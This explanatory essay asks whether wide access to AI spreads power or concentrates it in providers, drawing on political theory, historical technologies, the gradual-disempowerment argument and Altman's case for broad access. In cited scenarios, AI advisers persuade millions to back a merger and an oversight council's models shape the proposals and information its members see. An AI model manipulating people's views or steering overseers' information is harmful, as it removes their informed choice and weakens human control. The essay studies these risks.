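# Broad access to AI and the concentration of power over human decisions

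## What power, access, openness and opacity mean

General-purpose AI systems, which can draft a letter, explain a court ruling or repair software, came into mass use within a few years. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of people who use the leading systems each week at 700 million or more, though in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America probably fewer than one person in ten uses AI at all. A small number of companies train and run these systems. People disagree about whether such wide use spreads power among the users or concentrates it in the companies, partly because they use words such as "access" differently. Access can mean being able to log in to a system or having a vote on how it is run.

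Suppose that a million tenants ask the same assistant, on the same day, whether to sign a new lease. Each gets a clear, free answer that a lawyer would have charged for, and knows more than the day before. But all the answers come from one model, and one company chose how to train it, what standing instructions to give it and which requests it should refuse. If those choices make the model recommend signing slightly too often, that bias influences a million people, and no tenant can detect it from a single answer.

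Access runs in two directions here. The tenants have access to AI because they can use the system, on terms set by its provider (the company or body that trains or hosts a model and sets its instructions and terms of use). The system and its provider have access to the tenants' decisions because the tenants use the system while making up their minds. In an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, listed AI companies themselves as a tier of risk, partly because some of them are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users and could influence them. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that AI systems already structure people's choices in hiring, lending and medicine, even where a human formally has the last word. It also counts such systems as a fourth actor in society,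 beside people, states and enterprises. Even if one doesn't accept that classification, a company that can retrain or reinstruct a model also has a part in the decisions the model helps people make.

Much can depend on which model the million use. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models from American and Chinese developers on 576 requests from imaginary users who wanted to gain power or reduce someone else's. The most compliant model refused 1.0% of the requests and the least compliant refused 35.1%. Over a million such requests, those rates would produce 10,000 and 351,000 refusals. The study used invented requests and switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so its figures are not a forecast for a live service, but they show how much two providers' products can differ in their responses to the same requests.

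### Power to and power over

Political theorists use "power" in two senses, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005). "Power to" is a capacity to act. Thomas Hobbes described it as a person's present means to obtain some future good, and Hanna Pitkin pointed out that the word "power" comes from verbs meaning "to be able". "Power over" is a relation between people. Max Weber defined it as the probability that one actor in a relationship can carry out his will despite resistance. Some theorists treat "power over" as a kind of "power to", namely the capacity to impose one's will. Others, including Pitkin, think the two ideas are too different to combine.

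For the question of AI, it helps to combine the power to act and power over others in one definition. Power is then the ability to bring about what one wants, including against others' resistance or by shaping what they want. Stead and Hobbs use nearly the same definition, borrowed from Weber, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. It covers both a tenant who can act on her lease because she now understands it and a company that can steer a million tenants toward the choices it prefers.

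Because the definition of power includes the phrase "what one wants", a provider exercises power through a model's bias only if it knows of the bias and keeps it, or introduces it on purpose. When Martorell and colleagues swapped the nationalities of the user and of the person who stood to lose, refusal rates changed by at most 1.7 percentage points, or 17,000 people in a million. American and Chinese models were both more likely to help take power from the United States than from China. American companies seem unlikely to have planned this, but even an unintended bias can shift power among users.

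Owning a tool does not by itself give someone power over others. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) illustrates this with an armed sentry who orders a stranger to halt. The stranger halts because he is a soldier who believes in obeying sentries, and he would have done the same if the sentry were unarmed. A second stranger, who values getting in more than his own life, runs at the gate and is killed. The sentry has used force but has not got the obedience he demanded. Bachrach and Baratz suspected that the United States mistook the instruments of power for power itself when it armed Chiang Kai-shek's government in the Chinese civil war. An AI subscription is an instrument in the same sense. The argument is weaker when applied to "power to", the ability to do something oneself, since a tenant who can read her lease can do so whatever her landlord values, though she may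 still not get better terms.

They also warn against assuming that everybody who takes part in a decision in any degree has power, because an observer who starts from that assumption will find power widely spread wherever he looks. The same objection applies to using the number of people who use AI to measure how widely it has spread power.

Political scientists have described three ways of exercising power over others. The most obvious is to win an open dispute. Robert Dahl held that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He studied New Haven by asking whose preferences prevailed on contested issues, and concluded that no single elite ruled the city because different groups won on different issues. In AI, a provider could impose new terms on a software firm whose product runs on the provider's model. The firm might object but still sign,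 because without the model it has nothing to sell. Stead and Hobbs expect whoever controls indispensable AI infrastructure to be able to dictate terms this way.

Power can also keep a matter from ever becoming a dispute. *Two Faces of Power* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1962) notes that sociologists studying American towns kept finding that a few people held power, while political scientists kept finding that many did. It argues that researchers who watch only open decisions miss how decisions are confined to "safe" issues, which it calls nondecision-making. A small, everyday example is an automated hiring system that drops an applicant before the manager chooses whom to hire. The manager chooses freely among the remaining names but never considers hers.

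Steven Lukes also counted shaping what people want as a form of power. People who have come to want what suits the powerful will not resist, and they may have no grievance to keep off the agenda. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes an imagined case in which two AI companies propose to merge. Citizens ask their personal AI advisers what to think, and the advisers, most of them versions of the two companies' own models, argue persuasively that the merger serves the nation. Bachrach and Baratz would not have called this power, because in their account power requires a conflict and a threat that the other side understands. They classed manipulation as a form of force. Their definition is tidier, but it would leave out much of what an adviser to millions can do. Power in Lukes's wider sense is harder to prove, because showing that someone shaped another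 person's wants requires knowing what that person would have wanted otherwise.

Bachrach and Baratz also measure power in three ways that suit AI well. The scope of power is the range of matters it affects, its weight is how strongly it affects them, and its domain is the number of people affected. A landlord has great weight over a few tenants. The provider of the AI assistant those tenants use may have very little weight in any one lease, but its domain is a million people and its scope is whatever they ask about.

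### Concentration as a matter of shares

Power concentrates when the share held by a few rises, whether or not everyone's abilities also grow. Suppose the public has 90 units of ability to get things done and one company has 10. AI then doubles the public's ability to 180 and multiplies the company's by ten, to 100. Both can do more than before, but the company's share has risen from 10% to about 36%, so the public is in a weaker position than before in any contest between them.

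Real shares are hard to measure, so income is usually used instead. According to 80,000 Hours, no country today earns more than a quarter of the world's output, and no company earns as much as 1%. Stead and Hobbs describe how that could change even if nobody loses access to AI. A developer could make its systems widely available and still capture almost all the economic gain because of how the market is structured.

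Shares can also diverge among parties on the same growth path. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points to faster-than-exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. If two countries grow exponentially at the same rate, one that starts 10% larger stays 10% larger. Suppose instead that each country's size is one divided by the number of years left before its own notional date, and that the leader has ten years left and the follower eleven. The leader is then 10% larger. Nine years later, the leader has one year left and the follower two, so the leader is twice as large, even though the follower has grown more than fivefold and is still only one year behind.

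The philosopher Iris Marion Young objected to talk of shares of power because she saw power as a relation and not "a kind of stuff" that people hold in larger or smaller amounts. She thought that domination could persist in a society where power is widely dispersed. She is right that the units above do not exist. But a share can also describe a relation. Among the decisions that matter to a group of people, the share that goes the way a few want when the rest want something else can rise or fall.

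Whether power is becoming more equal also depends on whose shares we compare. 80,000 Hours allows that if competition between AI companies stays strong, steadily improving consumer models could even out differences in ability between people. That may well happen, but the company providing the models may also increase its lead over all its users.

### What the provider controls in a hosted model

A language model consists mainly of its weights, a very long list of numbers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the release of such models, explains that the weights determine how the model behaves by setting how much each part of an input counts towards the output. The weights come from training, in which a program runs through an enormous quantity of text, compares the model's guess at each next word with the word that actually follows, and slightly adjusts the weights to make a better guess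 more likely. The developer then trains the model further to answer questions, keep to a certain manner and decline certain requests. Bengio and colleagues report that gains in ability increasingly come from work done after the initial training.

Hosted access is the use of a model that runs on the provider's computers and that the provider can change, limit or withdraw. When a tenant types a question into an app on her phone, for example, the app usually sends it to the provider's computers. Software there puts a system prompt before her question. This is a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that the user does not normally see. The model computes a reply from both texts, and the provider's filters may block some or all of it before it reaches her screen.

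A line or two in the system prompt can change whether a model refuses a request. In their nationality tests, Martorell and colleagues gave the user's country only in the system prompt, and the models still refused users from China and its allies more often than others.

Companies that build products on a model mostly reach it through an application programming interface, or API, a set of commands that their software uses to send text to the model and get text back. The customer can usually write its own system prompt, and it controls what it asks and what it does with the answers. The provider keeps the weights, sets the price and terms of use, and can shut off access. It may also replace the model with a different one under the same name. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) raises the possibility that taking part in society will come to require AI systems that sit behind APIs controlled by a handful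 of corporations.

### Four cases: a chatbot, a download, a report and a seat

A free chatbot gives its users only access, which the provider can withdraw. Similarly, *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) observes that economies without leading AI companies of their own may adopt AI widely without controlling its financial, infrastructural or technical foundations.

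Openness is the publication of a system's parts so that others can inspect, run and change them. A developer can make a model downloadable by publishing only its weights, known as open weights, or can also publish the code and the training data. Anyone who has the weights, and computers powerful enough to run them, can write the system prompt, train the model further and keep the current version permanently, because the developer cannot take the copy back. They have no say in how the developer trains its next model or whether it publishes that one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists decentralising power among the benefits of downloadable weights. It also warns that releasing some models might enable acute misuse, while withholding others might concentrate a great deal of power.

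An open system can still be opaque, meaning that the people it affects cannot find out how or why it produces its outputs. Reading the billions of numbers in a model's file would not show them why it favoured signing the lease. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues note that such systems are partly opaque even to their designers, and company secrecy adds another kind of opacity.

A published safety report provides transparency, meaning information about a system or its provider's conduct that outsiders can read. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated a Frontier AI Safety Framework in 2025. Each framework describes how the company plans to manage risks as its models grow more capable. Readers can learn a good deal from it and criticise the company in public, but the document does not enable them to run or change the model. Most of these commitments are voluntary, so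 a company can usually rewrite its framework.

A seat on the body that sets the rules gives control, which is the ability to decide, alone or with others, what a system does, who may use it and on what terms. Someone can have this control without ever using the system. How much control a seat gives depends on the other members' votes and on which proposals and information reach the members. In a scenario from 80,000 Hours, one company holds three of the nine seats on a council that oversees all American AI development. It also supplies the AI systems that draft the council's proposals and determine what information the other members see. When the president proposes to block the company's merger, the council's models forecast economic collapse and the proposal is quietly dropped, even though the other members still hold their seats.

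People without a seat can also have some control if they have contestability, the practical ability to challenge a decision that affects them and have it changed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) finds that neither concentrated access nor wide diffusion is automatically safe, and that the outcome depends partly on whether decisions can be contested. For the tenants, contestability would mean a right to complain about the advice on leases to somebody who has to answer them and can make the provider correct it.

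## Why some technologies spread power and others concentrate it

Long before AI, writers tried to work out which inventions would help ordinary people and which would help those who ruled or employed them. Some looked at what a tool cost, some at who directed it, and some at the laws and organisations around it.

### Cheap weapons and costly ones

Two months after Hiroshima, George Orwell complained in *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945) that newspapers were ignoring the most urgent question about the bomb, which was how hard it was to make. He argued that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make, and that common people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He counted tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones.

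Orwell's main evidence was the history of guns. Workshops almost anywhere could make a flintlock musket, and he thought this made the American and French revolutions possible. The breech-loading rifle was more complex, but scores of countries could produce it, and it was cheap, easy to smuggle and used little ammunition. Boers, Bulgars, Moroccans and even Tibetans could therefore fight for their independence, sometimes successfully. After that, he argued, every development in military technique favoured the state over the individual. By his count, only five states could wage war on a grand scale in 1939, and only three in 1945.

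Orwell added that a simple weapon helps the weak only as long as the strong cannot counter it. A rifle is still cheap, but it achieves little against bombers. Orwell also simplified the history of gunpowder. Muskets helped the weak, but early modern kings used cannon, which few nobles could afford, to knock down the castles of those who defied them.

Orwell's forecast is a good test of his rule. He expected two or three super-states to hold the bomb, avoid using it on one another, and rule subject peoples who had lost all power to revolt. The bomb did stay costly, and few states have it. But by the mid-1970s most European colonies in Asia and Africa had become independent, and guerrillas with light weapons outlasted nuclear powers in Vietnam and Afghanistan. Orwell's rule leaves out that a government that wanted a working colony still needed its inhabitants to tap rubber, pay taxes and staff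 offices, which a bomb could not make them do.

### Who directs the tool

In *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (1964), the historian and critic Lewis Mumford argued that two kinds of technology have existed side by side since late Neolithic times. Democratic technology is small-scale production in which a craftsman or farmer stays in charge, even when using machines. Authoritarian technology began around the fourth millennium BC, when kings organised thousands of people into work armies, military armies and bureaucracies, which Mumford regarded as machines with human parts.

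The kings' human machines were powerful but had serious faults. Farming absorbed about 90% of the workforce, so the system was mostly confined to cities. The whole system could collapse if one link in the chain of command broke, and the people in it sometimes disobeyed. Even the Roman Empire, once it had broken resistance and collected its taxes, left its subjects a good deal of local self-government. Mumford thought automation had finally fixed the worst of these faults, because a machine has no purposes that might conflict with its owner's.

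Mumford thought people accept such a system because of what he called a "magnificent bribe". Everyone may claim food, transport, medical care, education and other goods in quantities that once only a few enjoyed. In return, they must take what the system offers, in the form and amounts it requires, and ask for nothing else. He didn't deny that the goods were real.

A free chatbot does well by Orwell's standard, since almost anyone with a phone can get one, but badly by Mumford's. A tenant who gets a clear answer about her lease benefits from the system that produced it but does not direct that system.

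One weakness in Mumford's argument is that he built authority into his definition of authoritarian technology, so putting a machine in that category doesn't prove anything about its effects. He called the inventors of computers, nuclear bombs and space rockets the pyramid builders of his age, but within twenty years hobbyists were programming computers at home. He did call his essay a warning and not a prediction.

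In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner separated the claim that a technology requires a certain political order from the weaker claim that it suits one. His example of a requirement is the atom bomb, which no society could safely keep without a strict chain of command. Solar power suits decentralised control but does not require it. A household can put panels on its own roof, but a large company can also cover a desert with them.

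Winner also showed that a machine can shift power without requiring a particular political order. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that cost more than $50,000. Any grower could buy one, but it was profitable only on large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while the harvest grew. Winner didn't think anyone had plotted this. The size of a grower's farm determined whether he gained from the harvester or went out of business.

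### Printing and the internet

Printing had most of the features of a technology that spreads power. A competent workshop could build a copy of a press, and by 1500 printers were at work in more than two hundred European towns. After 1517 they reproduced Martin Luther's pamphlets faster than the church could suppress them.

The English crown kept printing in a few hands for well over a century. In 1557 it gave a London guild, the Stationers' Company, control of the trade. A decree of 1586 confined presses to London, apart from one each at Oxford and Cambridge. With some interruptions, printers needed permission before publication until Parliament let the licensing law lapse in 1695. English presses worked the same way as those in freer places, so the difference came from the law.

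The internet made publishing far cheaper still. Yochai Benkler argued in *The Wealth of Networks* (2006) that newspapers and broadcasting had given few people a public voice because a printing plant or a transmitter cost so much. Networked computers gave ordinary people the means to produce information, and volunteers used them to write an encyclopaedia and major software without taking orders from a company or a government. Benkler knew that some sites drew far more readers than others, but he thought an unknown writer could still be heard because small sites clustered around shared interests and passed good material up to larger ones.

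Matthew Hindman argued in *The Myth of Digital Democracy* (2009) that being able to speak online does not mean being heard. He studied links and traffic and found that a few sites got most of the attention, both across the web and within individual political topics. Search engines reinforced this by favouring sites that already had many links, which brought those sites more visitors and more links. He also estimated that political sites received only about 0.1 percent of American web traffic.

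Attention can be very unequal even when anyone may publish. Suppose there are a million sites and each one's audience is inversely proportional to its rank, so the second site gets half as many visits as the first, the third gets a third as many, and so on. The top ten sites then receive about 20% of all visits, the top thousand just over half, and the bottom half-million together about 5%. Adding a new site at the bottom would barely change these shares. These figures come from an assumed pattern, not Hindman's measurements, but he found that attention online followed a pattern of this general kind.

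Benkler was right that the cost of speaking publicly had collapsed, and it matters that a person with a grievance can now publish it. But concentration depends on each speaker's share of the audience, which Hindman measured.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that who benefits from a new technology depends mostly on institutions. Better mills raised output in medieval England, but lords and abbeys took much of the gain because they could force peasants to use their mills for a fee. Wages barely rose during the early decades of British industrialisation. Workers did better later, when new machines created new tasks for them and they had unions and, eventually, the vote.

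Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, takes a similar view of weapons, using an image from Alex Roland's *War and Technology* in which a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. People make choices both when they invent a technology and when they adopt it. Those who want a technology can also pay others to invent it, as governments did with much military research.

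This explains the English presses better than Orwell's rule does. But an institution's power depends partly on technology. A union can win a strike because the factory can't run without its members. If the factory could run without them, the union would have much less bargaining power, even with the same legal rights.

### Five features that decide the direction

The cases suggest five things to ask about a new technology:

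- Cost of entry: how much do people need to spend to make it, and to use it well? A musket was cheap in both respects. Any grower could buy the tomato harvester, but only a large farm could make it pay.
- Control of supply: can somebody cut people off after they have come to depend on it? A smuggled rifle keeps working whatever its manufacturer wants, while an English printer could lose his licence.
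- What use reveals: do people learn how it works by using it? A gunsmith could take a musket apart and copy it. Typing queries into a search engine doesn't show anyone how it ranks the results.
- Attack and defence: does a cheap version help against an opponent who has an expensive one?
- Need for people: do rulers and employers still depend on large numbers of people for work, taxes and service?

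Unlike the other factors, the need for people depends on much more than the terms on which people get the tool, so it can fall even as the tool becomes cheaper, better and easier to obtain.

### How people could keep access and lose leverage

Leverage is the bargaining power people have because others need their work, taxes, service or consent. The argument that AI could destroy this leverage has two premises that need different kinds of evidence.

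The first premise is that ordinary people are treated as well as they are partly because they are needed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops this premise by dividing people's influence over economies and states into an explicit part, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and an implicit part that comes from doing the work. The paper describes the implicit part as easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas all want wages, and she can pay for it because somebody wants her work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of output, and labour's share of output has stayed near 60% for more than a century.

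States have also depended on educated workers to compete economically and on motivated soldiers to fight. Kulveit and colleagues, following the sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that this dependence pushed governments towards public schooling and wider political rights. Even a dictator depends on police who are willing to carry out his orders.

A theory of democracy by Acemoglu and James Robinson supports the premise by arguing that elites came to have less to lose from democracy and more to lose from resisting it. Landowners had good reason to fear voters, because a government can divide an estate among farmers fairly easily. A car factory is harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Industrial owners also benefit from educated workers, so they recover some of what they pay in taxes for schools. Meanwhile, crowded cities and mass armies made it more dangerous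 to refuse people the vote. The theory doesn't fit every country and leaves out culture, but it would help to explain why democracy became common only in the last two centuries or so, after some five thousand years in which most states were dictatorships.

Countries that live on oil or minerals, which political scientists call rentier states, offer a partial test because their governments need less from taxpayers. *Position* (2026), a paper that supports taxing AI use, says that oil income has removed the state's incentive to look after its people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty.

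This is hard to reconcile with the evidence from Oman. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, each then had a single ruler for decades, and both had resource income slightly above $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog's explanation is that rulers who faced a credible threat of revolt spent money on their people to stay in power.

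This makes the premise narrower but more convincing. A government that doesn't need people's taxes may neglect them or treat them well, and fear of revolt seems to be one factor in which it does. People can lose one source of leverage, such as the taxes they pay, and still be protected by another, such as the threat of revolt.

The second premise is that AI could remove several sources of people's power at once. Kulveit and colleagues point out that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator did the arithmetic, but somebody still had to know what to calculate. AI systems increasingly do both. Once they do a job better and more cheaply than people, a company that insists on human staff or close human supervision will lose business to one that doesn't, and governments will feel similar pressure from rival states. Companies could already be cutting back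 on training, because they have little reason to prepare people for work they expect to automate.

The same systems could replace people who serve the state. Soldiers and police can refuse to fire on a crowd, and governments have to avoid angering the families and towns they recruit from. Automated surveillance and weapons would weaken both checks. They might also let a government stop a protest before it starts, or help a small group seize power.

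This premise is a forecast, and economists have good reason to be wary of it. Labour kept its share of American output through a century of tractors, assembly lines and computers. People who think AI will be different are relying on the wide range of work it could do. If companies find it more profitable to build many narrow systems than one that can do nearly everything, people may keep finding work in the tasks those systems can't do. By contrast, *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, predicts that AI will keep improving after it can do people's jobs, and argues that there is no reason the jobs would come back.

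If both premises hold, people could have excellent AI and still lose leverage. Suppose a government has revenue of 100, of which 80 comes from taxes on people's work and spending. A general strike by half the workforce costs it 40. Later, AI companies' profits bring in 90 and people's work only 10. Everyone now has an AI assistant that can draft demands, find legal arguments and organise meetings. Even if this help brings the whole workforce out on strike, the government loses only 10.

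Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of this loss. In relative disempowerment, people may stay rich, through investments or public payments, while having less and less say over what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Only relative disempowerment is compatible with cheap assistants for everyone, and it could easily look like prosperity.

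The investor Marc Andreessen argues that AI companies should want to sell to everyone, just as Tesla wants to sell its cars to as many people as possible. *AI Risk and the Resource Curse* replies that Tesla sells cars to people who earn enough to buy them, and sells few to people with no earning power. Andreessen's point holds while most customers have wages. But even if it held forever, it would only show that people will have AI, as everyone does in the strike example.

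### Replies to the leverage argument

*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a corporate form for AI agents, responds to the worry about disempowerment by arguing that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. It also argues that the money from automation has to go somewhere, so governments can tax it and support those who lose their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues think that elections could continue but matter less, as politicians turn to AI systems for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them, and as citizens' cooperation becomes less necessary.

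Norway was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, and it has remained one with an oil fund now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti found in 2019 that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already relatively strong democracies did not. Good institutions can evidently withstand a large income that doesn't depend on taxpayers. Still, only about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue comes from oil, and the state has always needed Norwegian teachers, soldiers and tax officials. No country has ever been able to do without its people entirely, so there is no evidence on whether democracy would survive in one that could.

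A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* rejected the standard story of the resource curse. The published reply asked what the correct story was, which was a reasonable question but did not answer the objection. Another reader found the scenario implausible and was told that the argument covered a class of concerns likely to matter in many scenarios. That breadth makes the argument harder to refute but less useful as a forecast. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, is clearer about the odds. He treats an economy radically concentrated by AI, with broken democratic institutions, as a tail risk (an unlikely but very bad outcome). He thinks AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

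Jedlička objects instead that people in these stories barely fight back. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out feedback that slows the decline, such as organised opposition. He compares people's reaction to AI with a bank run, in which customers who believe a bank will fail cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. People might likewise revolt against automation because they expect it to make them powerless, well before it does. Jedlička calls such a rupture a "social singularity".

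Jedlička is right that the decline isn't automatic. But Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, and argue that companies which profit from automation would make it harder by using the money to influence laws and public opinion. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect the public to resist, but less reason to expect it to succeed. Resistance is more likely to succeed if it comes while strikes can still shut down services such as trains.

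*Position* therefore recommends that governments pass a "token tax" early, before they lose all incentive to do so. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model processes, so the tax would rise with AI use. It could pay for a great deal of support for citizens, but it would not restore their leverage. By the paper's own reasoning, a state that earns most of its money from taxing AI has less reason to care about its citizens, so the payments would need protection that makes them hard for a later government to stop.

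### How AI in 2026 scores

AI resembles both of Orwell's weapons in its cost of entry. Using it is as easy as getting a rifle, while building one of the best models is closer to building the bomb. Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money*, written after Anthropic delayed the wide release of its model Mythos, described a business dominated by Anthropic and OpenAI, in which even Meta and xAI seemed unable to keep up. The economist Jason Furman had earlier called the leading edge of AI fiercely competitive, and Noahpinion said other companies could still catch up if progress slowed. But even five or six strong competitors would be very few compared with the number of workshops that could make a musket.

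Winner's distinction separates training an AI model from running one. Training a frontier model currently comes close to requiring a large, rich organisation, but running a finished model doesn't, because the weights are a file that can be copied. Keeping that file on the provider's own computers suits the provider, but the technology doesn't require it.

Control of supply mostly favours the concentration of power. The provider of a hosted model can change it, withdraw it, or decide when people first get it. Anthropic held Mythos back because it was too good at hacking, and planned to use it to find flaws in important software before releasing it to the public. That may well have been the responsible choice, but a single company made it about a tool that others wanted. Models with open weights are the exception, though the largest ones need expensive computers to run.

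Using an AI system doesn't reveal much about how it works. Someone who talks to an assistant every day for a year will learn what it is good at, but not what was in its training data or system prompt, and she couldn't build another one.

The balance of attack and defence depends on the task. Noahpinion gives the example of hacking, where either side's use of a very strong model may force the other to pay for one at least as good. The same could happen in lawsuits, financial trading, advertising and the fight against fraud. In such contests, a cheap model may be little help against a stronger one. But many uses have no opponent. A tenant who wants to understand her lease needs only a model that reads contracts accurately, though she may be at a disadvantage if she then has to negotiate with a landlord who has a better one.

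Present AI scores best on whether those in power still need other people. Companies still need staff, armies still need soldiers, and governments still get most of their money from people who work and spend. In 2022, taxes on company profits made up only 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Early signs that people were losing leverage would include a steep rise in that share, driven by the profits of AI companies, or a police force that needed only a few dozen people to run it.

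## The argument for broad access, and users with unequal resources

OpenAI, which sells access to AI, also makes the best-known argument that broad access will keep power from concentrating. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, made the argument in *Our principles* (2026). He described one future in which a few companies use and control superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and another in which power is decentralised and held by people. He thinks the second is much better, so OpenAI aims to get truly general AI to as many people as possible. Altman expects AI to increase what people can do by far more than steam engines or electricity did.

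In August, Sam Altman told the podcaster David Senra that he worried about a few companies or individuals controlling AI while everyone else lost their say. He thought fear of AI could bring this about, because some people are so nervous about its dangers that they want to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, read this as a criticism of Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who favours more government regulation. Altman also predicted the greatest small-business boom anyone has seen, but conceded it would arrive later than he once believed.

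### What the argument needs

Altman doesn't present his case as a formal argument, but it needs four premises:

- Ability is a source of power.
- Access to AI gives people ability.
- The weak gain at least as much from access as the strong.
- Nobody can easily take access away or turn it against the person who has it.

The argument is most convincing where AI replaces help that money already buys. A landlord with forty flats probably has a lawyer and an accountant, while her tenant has neither. A good AI assistant gives the tenant a rough substitute for the lawyer, but the landlord little she didn't already have. The gap between them should therefore narrow even if both use the same model.

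Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, make this case for AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a person's behalf. They think agents could give ordinary people the kind of help that mostly the wealthy now get from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants. An agent could, for example, challenge an unfair charge or compare the small print in several contracts. Agents could also discover that thousands of customers share a grievance and help them complain or leave together. That would give customers more power over a company, which is rarely hurt by losing just one of them.

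Ability gives people the power to act, but it less reliably gives them leverage, because people with excellent AI assistants may still lose a strike if nobody needs their work.

Access to AI also helps people less if others refuse to deal with their AI. A tenant's agent can't compare flats on a site that blocks it, however good the model is. Pattison and colleagues point out that websites can block agents, sometimes secretly, and that Amazon, WhatsApp and the *New York Times* restrict automated access in their terms of service. Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agents.

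Access may not be secure. Altman can imagine periods when OpenAI would have to trade some of its users' empowerment for more resilience, by which he means society's ability to withstand the risks of AI. Even without restricting access, a provider could use its model's advice to influence people.

OpenAI doesn't claim that access is enough. In his first principle, Altman also says that key decisions about AI should be made through democratic processes and according to egalitarian principles, not by AI labs alone. He thinks governments may also need new economic models so that everyone can share in the value AI creates. His argument is therefore stronger than the one critics attack when they accuse him of promising that a chatbot subscription will make people equal.

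The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* makes a better criticism, which is that Altman contrasts control by a few companies with AI in the hands of the people and leaves out the option of many competing providers. This allows OpenAI to present itself as decentralising AI while remaining a central provider. The Decoder also finds it unclear how democratic decisions about AI would work while AI labs are spending millions on lobbying through Super PACs, American political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums.

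Both of Altman's futures could come true at once. Everybody on Earth might use general AI every day while one company controlled it. This would satisfy Altman's goal of access for as many people as possible, but not his demand for democratic decisions. Competition would make it easier for a dissatisfied user to leave, but it wouldn't give her a vote on how any company ran its models.

### When equal gains leave shares unchanged

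Two people can gain the same amount from AI or the same percentage, and the difference matters when they compete. Economists who study contests such as lawsuits and lobbying often use a formula that goes back to Gordon Tullock:

share = x^r / (x^r + y^r)

Here x is one side's resources, y is the other side's, and r measures how strongly the outcome depends on resources. If r is 0, each side gets an equal share, regardless of its resources. If r is very large, the side with more resources gets nearly everything. The share can represent either part of a disputed sum or the chance of winning all of it.

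Suppose a landlord with 10 units of resources and a tenant with 1 are fighting over a deposit. The numbers are made up for illustration.

| What happens | Landlord's resources | Tenant's resources | r | Landlord's share | Tenant's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side has AI | 10 | 1 | 1 | 90.9% | 9.1% |
| AI multiplies both sides' resources by 5 | 50 | 5 | 1 | 90.9% | 9.1% |
| AI adds 10 units to each side | 20 | 11 | 1 | 64.5% | 35.5% |
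| The outcome depends more on resources | 10 | 1 | 2 | 99.0% | 1.0% |

If AI multiplies everyone's resources by five, the tenant can do five times as much but still gets 9.1% of the deposit. If AI instead adds 10 units to each side's resources, as giving everyone a free lawyer might, her share nearly quadruples. When r is 1, her share rises only if her resources grow by a larger percentage than the landlord's.

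A higher r would hurt the tenant even if nobody's resources changed. The value of r could rise if disputes that once depended partly on luck or a judge's sympathy came to depend mostly on who filed the better-researched argument. If AI both added 10 units to each side and raised r to 2, the tenant would get 23.2%, still much more than she started with. A large, equal addition can help the weaker side even when r rises.

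### Weaker workers often gain more

The best evidence for Altman's view comes from studies of people doing their ordinary jobs. In a 2025 paper, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a large software company. The company introduced an AI assistant gradually, so the researchers could compare workers who had it with workers who were still waiting for it. The assistant, which ran on a version of GPT-3, followed each customer chat and suggested replies that the worker could use or ignore.

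With the assistant, workers resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The less skilled and less experienced improved by about 30%, while the best workers became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. Workers with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as workers with more than six months' experience who didn't. This is probably because the assistant had learned from the chats of the company's best workers and passed their habits on to everybody else.

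This resembles the case in which AI adds resources to each side, except that the strongest workers gained almost nothing. But a gain of this size would not help the tenant much, even if the landlord gained nothing. If her resources grew by 30%, her share would rise from 9.1% to 11.5%. The gains in the support centre mattered because the workers' performance was fairly similar to begin with.

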